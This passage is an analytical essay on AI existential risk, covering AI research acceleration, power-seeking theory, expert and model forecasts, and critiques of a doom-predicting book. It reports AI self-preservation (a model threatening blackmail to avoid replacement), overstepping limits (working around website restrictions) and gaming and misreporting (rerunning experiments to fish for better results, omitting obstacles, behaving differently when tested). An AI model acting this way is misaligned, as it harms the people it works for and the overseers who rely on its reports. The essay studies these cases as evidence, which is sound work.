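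One reason for doubting premise A was the idea that AI can only repeat what people already know how to do, and these proofs remove it. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) points out that sceptics had chosen this test themselves. He writes that twenty years ago even his most conservative colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and solved the great prize problems. Both have now happened, and he criticises people who respond by choosing a new test. A test named in advance is better evidence than one chosen afterwards, because people can always find something that AI can't yet do. Still, a computer can check a proof, so the results don't show how AI will do in fields where computers can't check the answers.

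### Can AI do AI research?

AI research matters more to premise A than most other work, because systems that can improve their successors might shorten the doubling time further. METR spent three months studying this inside the AI company Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast seeming reasonable, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. METR notes that much of the evidence its researchers found most informative had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic redacted most of this evidence, so outsiders have to take part of the estimate on trust.

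*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI with less impressive results. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each got 3,000 hours on the specialised chips that train AI, and had to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Sol achieved 35% of the paper's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Newer models that had probably seen the paper did better, but still failed to match its improvement.

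The two findings are compatible. AI can speed up a company's research by writing code and running experiments while people choose what to try, whereas Epoch tested AI working without people. The test also involved only one discovery, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says METR's estimate moved him strongly towards the claim that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately towards the claim that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A doubling of speed shows that a shortage of computing power hasn't yet cancelled out the extra labour, but the shortage could do so later.

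### Changing one's mind, and how far

Such evidence led the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to shorten his forecast in 2026. Earlier that year he would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. In November Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had spent three months debating the question, watching progress on tasks with checkable answers, and considering what it meant for AI research. The change carries some weight because it went against his public position. Patel (2026) recalls in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that he had argued for a year and a half that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. But much of his evidence comes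 from work that a computer can check, so readers who doubt that this progress carries over to other work should change their forecast less than he did.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's estimate implied a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI. Three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now expect that in 2027 a company will have AI good enough to replace all its human researchers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already expected fast progress and changed his forecast only slightly. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who had to change their forecast a lot must have made a mistake earlier.

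Others still expect a long wait. In the debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would leave AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz 2026). The latest dates come from a panel covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

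| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow a government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Institute's superforecasters | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047, if it comes this century |
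| Institute's experts | The same | Median 2050, if it comes this century |

Some of the disagreement arises because the milestones differ in difficulty. The panel also answered in April and May, before the Navier–Stokes proof and METR's study of Anthropic. Its medians are also conditional on the milestone arriving this century. An expert whose median is 2050, and who sees an 80% chance of the milestone arriving this century, gives it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050.

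Premise A has no deadline, though, so it would still be true if Erdil is right about 2040. Doubts about the trend are strong reasons not to be confident in 2028 or 2030, but much weaker reasons to think that nobody will ever build superhuman AI. Premise A would be false only if something stopped development permanently, such as a treaty, a war or a technical limit, and a graph of past progress contains little information about any of these.

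### Theory: most goals give reasons to seek power

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the main theoretical argument for premise B. It is hard to specify exactly what we want, as King Midas found when his food turned to gold. Staying switched on, gaining resources and keeping its goal unchanged will help a system achieve whatever goal it ends up with, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called instrumental convergence. If the goal is slightly wrong and people try to correct it, the system has a reason to resist, and a superhuman system might succeed. Alignment would be hard because developers might have to get it right before they can see their mistakes.

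Suppose an AI can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its preferences among the four outcomes are random, there is a 3 in 4 chance that it can reach its favourite only by staying on. If staying on offers 99 outcomes, the chance is 99%. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They showed that in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it best to keep one's options open.

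The argument applies directly to superhuman systems, so it doesn't require extrapolating from today's models. But it is about what an ideal agent with randomly chosen goals would do, and developers don't choose goals at random, since they train systems to be useful and reject many that aren't. Preferring to stay switched on in a toy example is also very different from taking power away from people.

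In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants that desires are random, but finds that rational agents lean towards only some of the things on Bostrom's list. They tend to preserve their desires, leave less to chance and keep more choices for later, but he finds no general tendency for them to improve themselves or acquire resources. He concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would probably be catastrophic. David Thorstad, one of Carlsmith's reviewers, has raised further objections to the theorems.

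A defender can reply that companies want AI that finishes long, difficult projects, and that being switched off or running out of resources gets in the way of most of them. Training on such projects might give a system far-reaching goals that power would help it achieve, or only a habit of completing the task at hand within the limits given. Which of these happens is then the important question, and the theorems can't answer it because they assume a system that already has goals.

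Expert opinion is not much help here. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports survey responses from 111 experts, only about a tenth of the people contacted. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, while 37% expected future AI to be tools without goals of their own. But 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name, so many of those who accepted its conclusion can't have been persuaded by the standard argument for it.

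### Analogy: evolution and human dominance

Evolution is the closest precedent for training an intelligent system. Natural selection favoured humans who left more descendants, yet humans mostly don't aim to leave more descendants. They want things like food, sex and status, which used to lead to descendants, and when they invented contraception they used it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) use this example in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. By analogy, a superhuman AI might learn goals that match its makers' wishes during training but stop matching them once it has new abilities.

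In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope objected that evolution and AI training are too different. Evolution changes genes, which only set up a brain that then learns for itself, so it can't correct a particular person who starts to want the wrong things. AI developers adjust the system itself throughout its training, and they can test it and try again. Animal breeding is arguably a closer match, because people selected the animals for a purpose, and it produced friendly dogs. But dogs are less intelligent than their breeders, while superhuman AI would be more intelligent than its developers. Each analogy leaves out something that may be decisive, so neither should change a credence in B very much.

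Another popular analogy is with how humans have treated other animals. Gorillas now depend on human decisions for their survival because humans are more intelligent. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the prospect of humans ending up in the gorillas' position "the gorilla problem". The obvious objection is that gorillas did not design humans. The analogy is also more relevant to premise C, that misaligned systems could take control, than to B. It shows what a more capable species can do to a less capable one when their interests conflict, but not how hard it would be to build a system whose interests don't conflict with ours.

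### The behaviour of current models

Much more evidence from real AI systems has become available since 2025. Developers publish reports called system cards on how they tested a new model, and they sometimes disclose incidents. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Anthropic described a test in which the model worked for an invented company and learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In 84% of trials the model threatened to expose the affair, even when its replacement was said to share its values. Anthropic had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid replacement.

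More recent cases arose without such staging. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In Epoch AI's research test, both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance made a useless method look better. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was intentional cheating rather than confusion.

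The argument is that if developers can't fully control the goals of today's models, they will find it harder to control those of superhuman AI, which would be more capable and more difficult to check. The main objection is that the problems with today's models may be ordinary faults of an immature technology, which developers will fix as they fix others.

There is evidence for that view too. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than an earlier model, though in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles to their work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues used AI agents to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, in small models. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced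 researchers. If this works for large models and for failures that are harder to measure, better AI could make alignment easier.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope give more general reasons for optimism in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023). They argue that developers can inspect and change every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a human brain. They also argue that language models pick up detailed knowledge of human values early on, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Critics answer that a system can know what people value without sharing those values.

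### How much the behaviour should count

People often argue about such cases by asking whether they fit premise B. That is the wrong test, because a case can fit B perfectly and fit the opposite just as well. What matters is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if the premise is true divided by its probability if the premise is false. Bayes's rule then gives the new odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

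Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 (odds of 1 to 1) that superhuman AI will be hard to align, and is about to see whether a current model exaggerates its research results. They think there is a 90% chance that it will if alignment is hard, and a 60% chance even if alignment is fairly easy, because today's training methods are crude either way. If the model exaggerates, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, and the credence rises only to 0.6. If it reports honestly, the ratio is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, and the credence falls to 0.2. The honest report changes the credence more because the person thought it was less likely.

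Applying the 1.5 again for every new incident would be a mistake. Five incidents would give a ratio of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and a credence of 0.88. But if all five come from similar models trained in similar ways, the first makes the other four likely whether or not B is true, so those four may add very little evidence for B.

The same reasoning explains why people disagree about what AI's good behaviour shows. One of the main points in the debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo was how much it matters that current AI mostly seems to be nice. Suppose two people both start with a credence of 0.5 that alignment is hard, and agree that models would very probably (95%) seem nice by now if it were easy. The first thinks models had an 80% chance of seeming nice even if alignment is hard, because companies train away the bad behaviour they can see and the serious problems appear only in more capable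 systems. The ratio is then 0.80/0.95, and this person's credence drops to 0.46. The second thinks that a hard problem would already be showing, and gives niceness only a 30% chance if alignment is hard, so their credence drops to 0.24.

Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence about a model's goals if the model can tell that it is being tested. It would probably behave well whether or not its goals are what its makers intended, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra recorded more signs than before that the model could tell when it was being tested. The two people would learn more from how often models misbehave in ordinary use as they become more capable. A steady fall would count against the view that serious problems grow with capability, and a steady rise would count equally against the view that they are only the faults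 of an immature technology.

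## Forecasters, AI researchers and language models asked for a probability

When people disagree this widely, one remedy is to ask many of them for a probability and combine the answers. The combined answer is usually better than a typical single one because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. But shared mistakes don't cancel, so if everyone relies on the same misleading evidence, the combined answer can be as wrong as a single one. Published figures for AI risk also describe different events, which is partly why they range from far below 1% to above 20%.

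### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other threats to humanity. Participants worked in teams through four stages, explained their forecasts in writing, and could win prizes for good explanations. Hadshar wrote up the AI results with the institute and gives the median forecasts of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

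| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: over 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction: fewer than 5,000 humans left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters'. Most of the gap seems to come from disagreement about whether AI will cause mass death at all. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe implies that superforecasters expected roughly 18% of catastrophes by 2100 to end in extinction, and experts 25%. These figures are rough because they are ratios of medians.

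Doubts about whether advanced AI will arrive explain only a little of the gap between superforecasters and experts. In a survey after the tournament, participants gave a probability of human extinction assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. For extinction by 2100, the figure rose with this assumption from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered and from 2% to 6% among the experts, so the gap shrank from ninefold to sixfold. For extinction by 2200, the figures were 3% and 7%, a gap of about twofold. The later questions did not specify AI as the cause, so part of the increase may come from other dangers.

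Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize for it. The institute therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. Those who did this best gave lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, had 0.24%. If people who are good at predicting opinions are also good at predicting events, these results are evidence for the lower numbers. But superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting each other, and they are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

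After four months of discussion, neither side had changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence by Bayes's rule, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed and had little fear of being proved wrong about a distant date. Consistent with the second explanation, the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

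Some of the difference may not be specific to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for biological threats and nuclear weapons. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The median of such a group depends partly on where the organisers recruited.

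### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran another, smaller study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, this time only on AI risk. It chose 22 participants because they disagreed about that risk. The "skeptic" group had nine superforecasters and two experts. The "concerned" group had eleven experts recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other people in effective altruism. Over eight weeks the median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

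They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that keeps the world's population below a million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. This definition is stricter than Carlsmith's because it excludes a future in which AI permanently rules over billions of prosperous people.

The median skeptic started at 0.10% and the median concerned participant at 25%. They finished at 0.12% and 20%, which reduced the ratio between them from 250 to 167. The debate had little to do with this change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because of the attention AI risk had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

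The two groups agreed on something close to premise A. The skeptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about what would happen after that. Misunderstanding probably didn't cause the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

The institute had hoped to find cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments but said a demonstration would worry them, while years without one would reassure the concerned group. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow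 the gap between a typical pair from the two groups by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The gap narrowed much more when the groups looked further ahead. The institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being. The concerned group's median was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%. The concerned group's median estimate of the year in which AI would displace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. A good part of the 250-fold gap is therefore a disagreement about speed. The groups also differed on how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be even for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

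More general disagreements lay behind these differences. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to arguments with several logical steps, which the skeptics thought were a poor way to forecast. Carlsmith's argument has six steps, so a person's opinion of such arguments may affect their overall probability more than the evidence for any one premise does.

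Another highly informative crux was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks it was informative mostly because people expect their peers to respond to good evidence. That is reasonable, but it means eleven people who agree may have far fewer than eleven separate reasons for their view.

### How the forecasts have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, including four on AI progress. On those four, both groups had thought the actual results unlikely, and the superforecasters were further off.

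| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI performs at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

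Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each row and multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. This overstates the evidence because multiplying the ratios treats the four outcomes as independent, when all of them followed from the same rapid improvement in language models. The Olympiad result alone gives a ratio of 3.7. In addition, the experts were right about the speed of AI progress, but they could still be wrong about extinction.

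Across all the resolved questions, which included climate technology and weapons, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. They easily beat educated members of the public, but the typical individual was less accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Errors about AI also go in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters expected scores close to 90% on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified by the end of 2025, but actual scores stayed nearer to 80%.

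The institute also compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their risk estimates for 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so there is no reason yet to prefer 0.38% to 3%, or the reverse. The test was small, with only thirty-eight questions, many of them about things that change slowly. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability of that at 1% and experts at 9%.

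The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts by about one standard deviation, a large gain, though it was still no more accurate than extending the trend. Taking the median removes mistakes peculiar to one person, but it could not correct for most participants' belief that AI would improve more slowly than it did.

### Surveys of AI researchers

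*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023. Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction. For the most general question, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

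This event is broader than the tournament's because it includes permanent disempowerment and has no deadline. Another version of the question set a limit of 100 years, and the third asked only about catastrophes caused by humans being unable to control advanced AI. Depending on the version, 41.2% to 51.4% of respondents gave a probability above 10%.

The format of the answer can affect estimates even more than the wording of the question. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median extinction risk was 5% among people who answered in percentages and about 1 in 15 million among those who answered in odds. The two versions also gave different example probabilities, which may have influenced the answers. The effect is probably smaller for researchers and superforecasters, who think about probabilities more often, but nobody has measured it.

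Answers also depend on who chooses to respond. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked the audience of a Harvard event on AI risk nearly the same question. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' median. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and AI had advanced a good deal in the two years between the surveys. The question they answered was also about AI advances that continue "unimpeded", which may have raised the answers further.

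Field asked experts which statements they agreed with instead of asking for a probability. The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off, and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected drives for self-preservation to emerge and wanted developers to go more slowly. Academics rated the statement about switching AI off 2.93 on average, and safety researchers rated it 1.29, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

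If beliefs come in clusters like these, averaging the answers premise by premise can produce a set of answers that nobody in the group holds. Half the group might be sure that B and C are both true, and the other half that both are false. Each premise would then average 50%, and multiplying the averages as if the premises were independent would give 25%, although half the group accepts the whole argument.

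Field also found that the least concerned experts knew least about safety research, and suggests that better explanations of its basic concepts would help. They may, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so the survey can't show whether knowledge or concern came first. It also included only about ten safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship. Agreement with a statement is hard to interpret too. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth agreed with both. They may have thought that a 2% risk is serious and a colleague's estimate of 30% is absurd, but an agreement scale doesn't record those probabilities.

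### A distribution over five levels of harm

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team from MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each AI risk they knew about, from a list of 24, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic.

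This keeps information that an average loses. The experts expected "dangerous capabilities" and "competitive dynamics" to be equally severe on average (3.49 out of 5 each) if governments and companies add no new safeguards, but they gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophe and the second 16.6%. They gave AI pursuing its own goals against human wishes, the risk closest to premises B and C, about a 17% chance of catastrophe, or 9% if companies and governments take practical, cost-effective precautions.

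These numbers are much higher than the 0.35% that AI experts in the tournament gave to an AI catastrophe by 2030, but they refer to very different events. The tournament counted only the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues counted an event as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, a financial loss of over $100 billion, or damage such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. Their financial threshold is a tenth of the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and he thought humanity would more likely than not keep control even if that premise held. Someone could therefore accept the 21.5% and still think human extinction almost impossible.

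Adding up the risks would also be a mistake, because the categories overlap. A single AI-designed pandemic could count under several of them. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those 18 were independent and had exactly 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a joint probability from their results, because they did not ask for one.

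They also report a margin of error for each figure. The range for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts. It doesn't account for the possibility that such experts, as a group, worry too much or too little. Only 20% of the people the team invited, directly or through colleagues, completed the survey. These respondents rated only the risks in their own field, where they may be more worried than most. They also disagreed most about the catastrophic end of the scale, which matters most for AI risk.

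### Turning many answers into one

Grace and colleagues' median of 5% and mean of 16.2% come from the same 1,321 answers, so a journalist can truthfully report either as what AI researchers think. A third way to combine the answers is the geometric mean of odds, which converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the odds of all n people together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability.

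Suppose five people put the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 20% and 70%. The table shows the three headline figures and how they change if one person's estimate becomes more extreme.

| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 20%, 70% | 20.2% | 10% | 5.5% |
| The 70% becomes 99% | 26.0% | 10% | 10.9% |
| The 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 20.2% | 10% | 1.4% |

The mean depends heavily on the highest answers and is almost the same whether the lowest answer is one in a thousand or one in a million. The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to extremes at either end, and a single answer of 0% makes it zero. At least one in twenty of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave 0% or very close to it, so anyone using this method on their answers would first have to decide how to handle the zeros. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers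 are, even if people had good reasons for giving them.

The mean is the right credence for someone who thinks that one of the five has the correct probability but has no idea which. The median makes sense if the extreme answers are mostly careless or insincere. The geometric mean of odds has the advantage of fitting Bayes's rule. If new evidence triples everyone's odds, the group's odds also triple, which is not generally true of the mean.

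The choice of how to combine forecasts matters most when a group is split into two camps. Giving equal weight to the skeptics' 0.10% and the concerned group's 25% yields a mean of 12.6% and a geometric mean of odds of 1.8%. The median of all 22 participants would be even less informative, since one more person in either camp could move it from one camp to the other. Probably none of the participants believes the risk is 12.6%, but a reader who sees only that average would not guess this.

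### Language models that agree with each other

By this standard, language models agree with one another more than any other group of respondents so far. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey, word for word. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, a fifth of the researchers' 23.0. In 88% of answers, the models gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

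Kauk concludes that the models' 241 answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. Developers train their models on much of the same text, including published surveys of experts, and often adjust them afterwards by similar methods. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, and more may have relied on them without mentioning it. The usual formula for the uncertainty of an average, the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers, assumes that the answers are independent. Its result here, 4.6/√241 or 0.3 percentage points, therefore probably understates the uncertainty.

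A simple formula shows how quickly this reduces the value of a large sample. If the errors of n respondents all have the same size, and any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent respondents. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two. Even with a correlation of 0.1 it is fewer than ten, and adding thousands more models could never raise it above ten. Nobody knows the true correlation, because finding it would require knowing how wrong each model is. The close agreement can't settle the matter, since shared training would produce it whether or not 10% is a good estimate.

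Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain as simple repetition. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, with a typical model's estimate rising from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. When models reasoned for longer, their best guess hardly changed, but the upper end of the range they gave went up. Better models may know more about what AI can do, or they may just remember more of what people have written about AI risk. Newer models, however, agree with each other more closely without giving higher estimates. Kauk suggests testing whether models give similar estimates when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. If those models still settled near 10%, copied survey results could not explain it, although the models would still have learned from the same human arguments.

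## How sure to be: the dispute over "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far surer of catastrophe than most of the people and language models in those surveys. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is its thesis, with "it" meaning superintelligence. *Book Review*, a long review on the forum LessWrong, adds the qualifications missing from the title, which are that people build superintelligence under roughly present conditions and with techniques close to current ones.

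The thesis is therefore about premises B and C, assuming A is true. Someone who gave the thesis 99%, but thought there was only a 50% chance that anyone will build superintelligence in this way, would put the overall risk from it at about 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban to try to make premise A false.

Yudkowsky and Soares start from the fact that developers grow AI systems more than they design them, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). Training adjusts billions of numbers until a system behaves well, but nobody can tell from those numbers what the system has come to want. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…*, an online supplement to the book, gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. It might end up caring about smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks, since any of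 these could produce a red barn. A much more capable system would have new ways to get what it wanted, most of which would have nothing to do with barns. Yudkowsky and Soares think that only a tiny fraction of possible drives would keep humans safe, and that a superintelligence with any other drives would defeat us.

### Easy calls and hard calls

The book doesn't predict when superintelligence will arrive or how it would kill people, which it calls "hard calls". An "easy call" is a prediction about an outcome that stays the same however the details turn out. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two of the book's examples: an ice cube in a glass of hot water will melt, though nobody can work out where each molecule will go, and your lottery ticket will lose, though nobody knows which numbers will come up. Adler's review, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone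 Dies*, describes easy calls as predictions about endpoints.

The ice cube is predictable because almost every path open to its molecules ends in water. But suppose you are only 80% sure that the glass contains hot water, and otherwise it is empty and in a freezer. The chance that the ice melts is then about 80%, however many molecules it has. Not knowing which weapon a superintelligence would use is like not knowing the paths of the molecules, and may hardly matter. But uncertainty about whether training produces dangerous goals is like uncertainty about what is in the glass, so it limits how sure we can be of the outcome.

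The book's chess example has a similar limit. Stockfish, a chess program, will beat any human, though nobody can predict which moves it will play. But if its programmers told it to lose, its skill would make a human victory easy to predict. And if it started with only a king, it could not checkmate anyone. The usual prediction is easy because the rules set the players against each other and give them equal pieces. So the analogy supports premise C, that misaligned systems could take control, much better than premise B. Similarly, Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would choose to.

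Quirk also searched the book for the phrase "easy call" and listed twelve examples, including one that failed. In that example, the flight attendant Vesna Vulović survived a 1972 plane crash that should have killed her, and the book's authors mention her as a reason for hope. The examples that came true are not much of a track record, because the authors chose them knowing the results. A real test would need a list of easy calls written down before the results were known. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* considers Yudkowsky's past predictions and finds no strong reason to give his current confidence a great deal of weight.

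### Five ways to avoid catastrophe

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at 2.6%. He listed five ways the world might avoid it and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had failed. Max Harms, a researcher at the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, checked the meaning of each step with him before replying in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*.

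| Way of avoiding catastrophe | Chance that it works if the earlier ones fail | Chance of catastrophe still left |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods work, and developers use them | 70% | 8.1% |
| Near misses frighten people into shutting the systems down | 60% | 3.2% |
| Even a superintelligence can't defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

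The arithmetic is right (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.0259), but the result includes the chance that nobody builds superintelligence, and the book's thesis is about what happens if somebody does. Dividing by 0.9 gives a risk of 2.9% in that case. The chance that people would shut the systems down after near misses also lowers his estimate. Without it, his other numbers would imply a risk of 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 7.2%. Part of his optimism is therefore a belief that humanity will do roughly what the book recommends, but later.

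He gives a separate 8% to catastrophes in which people misuse AI. Harms points out that the book's title would still be true if superintelligence killed everyone through such misuse. Adding the two figures gives about 10.6%, although the 8% may include disasters caused by weaker systems.

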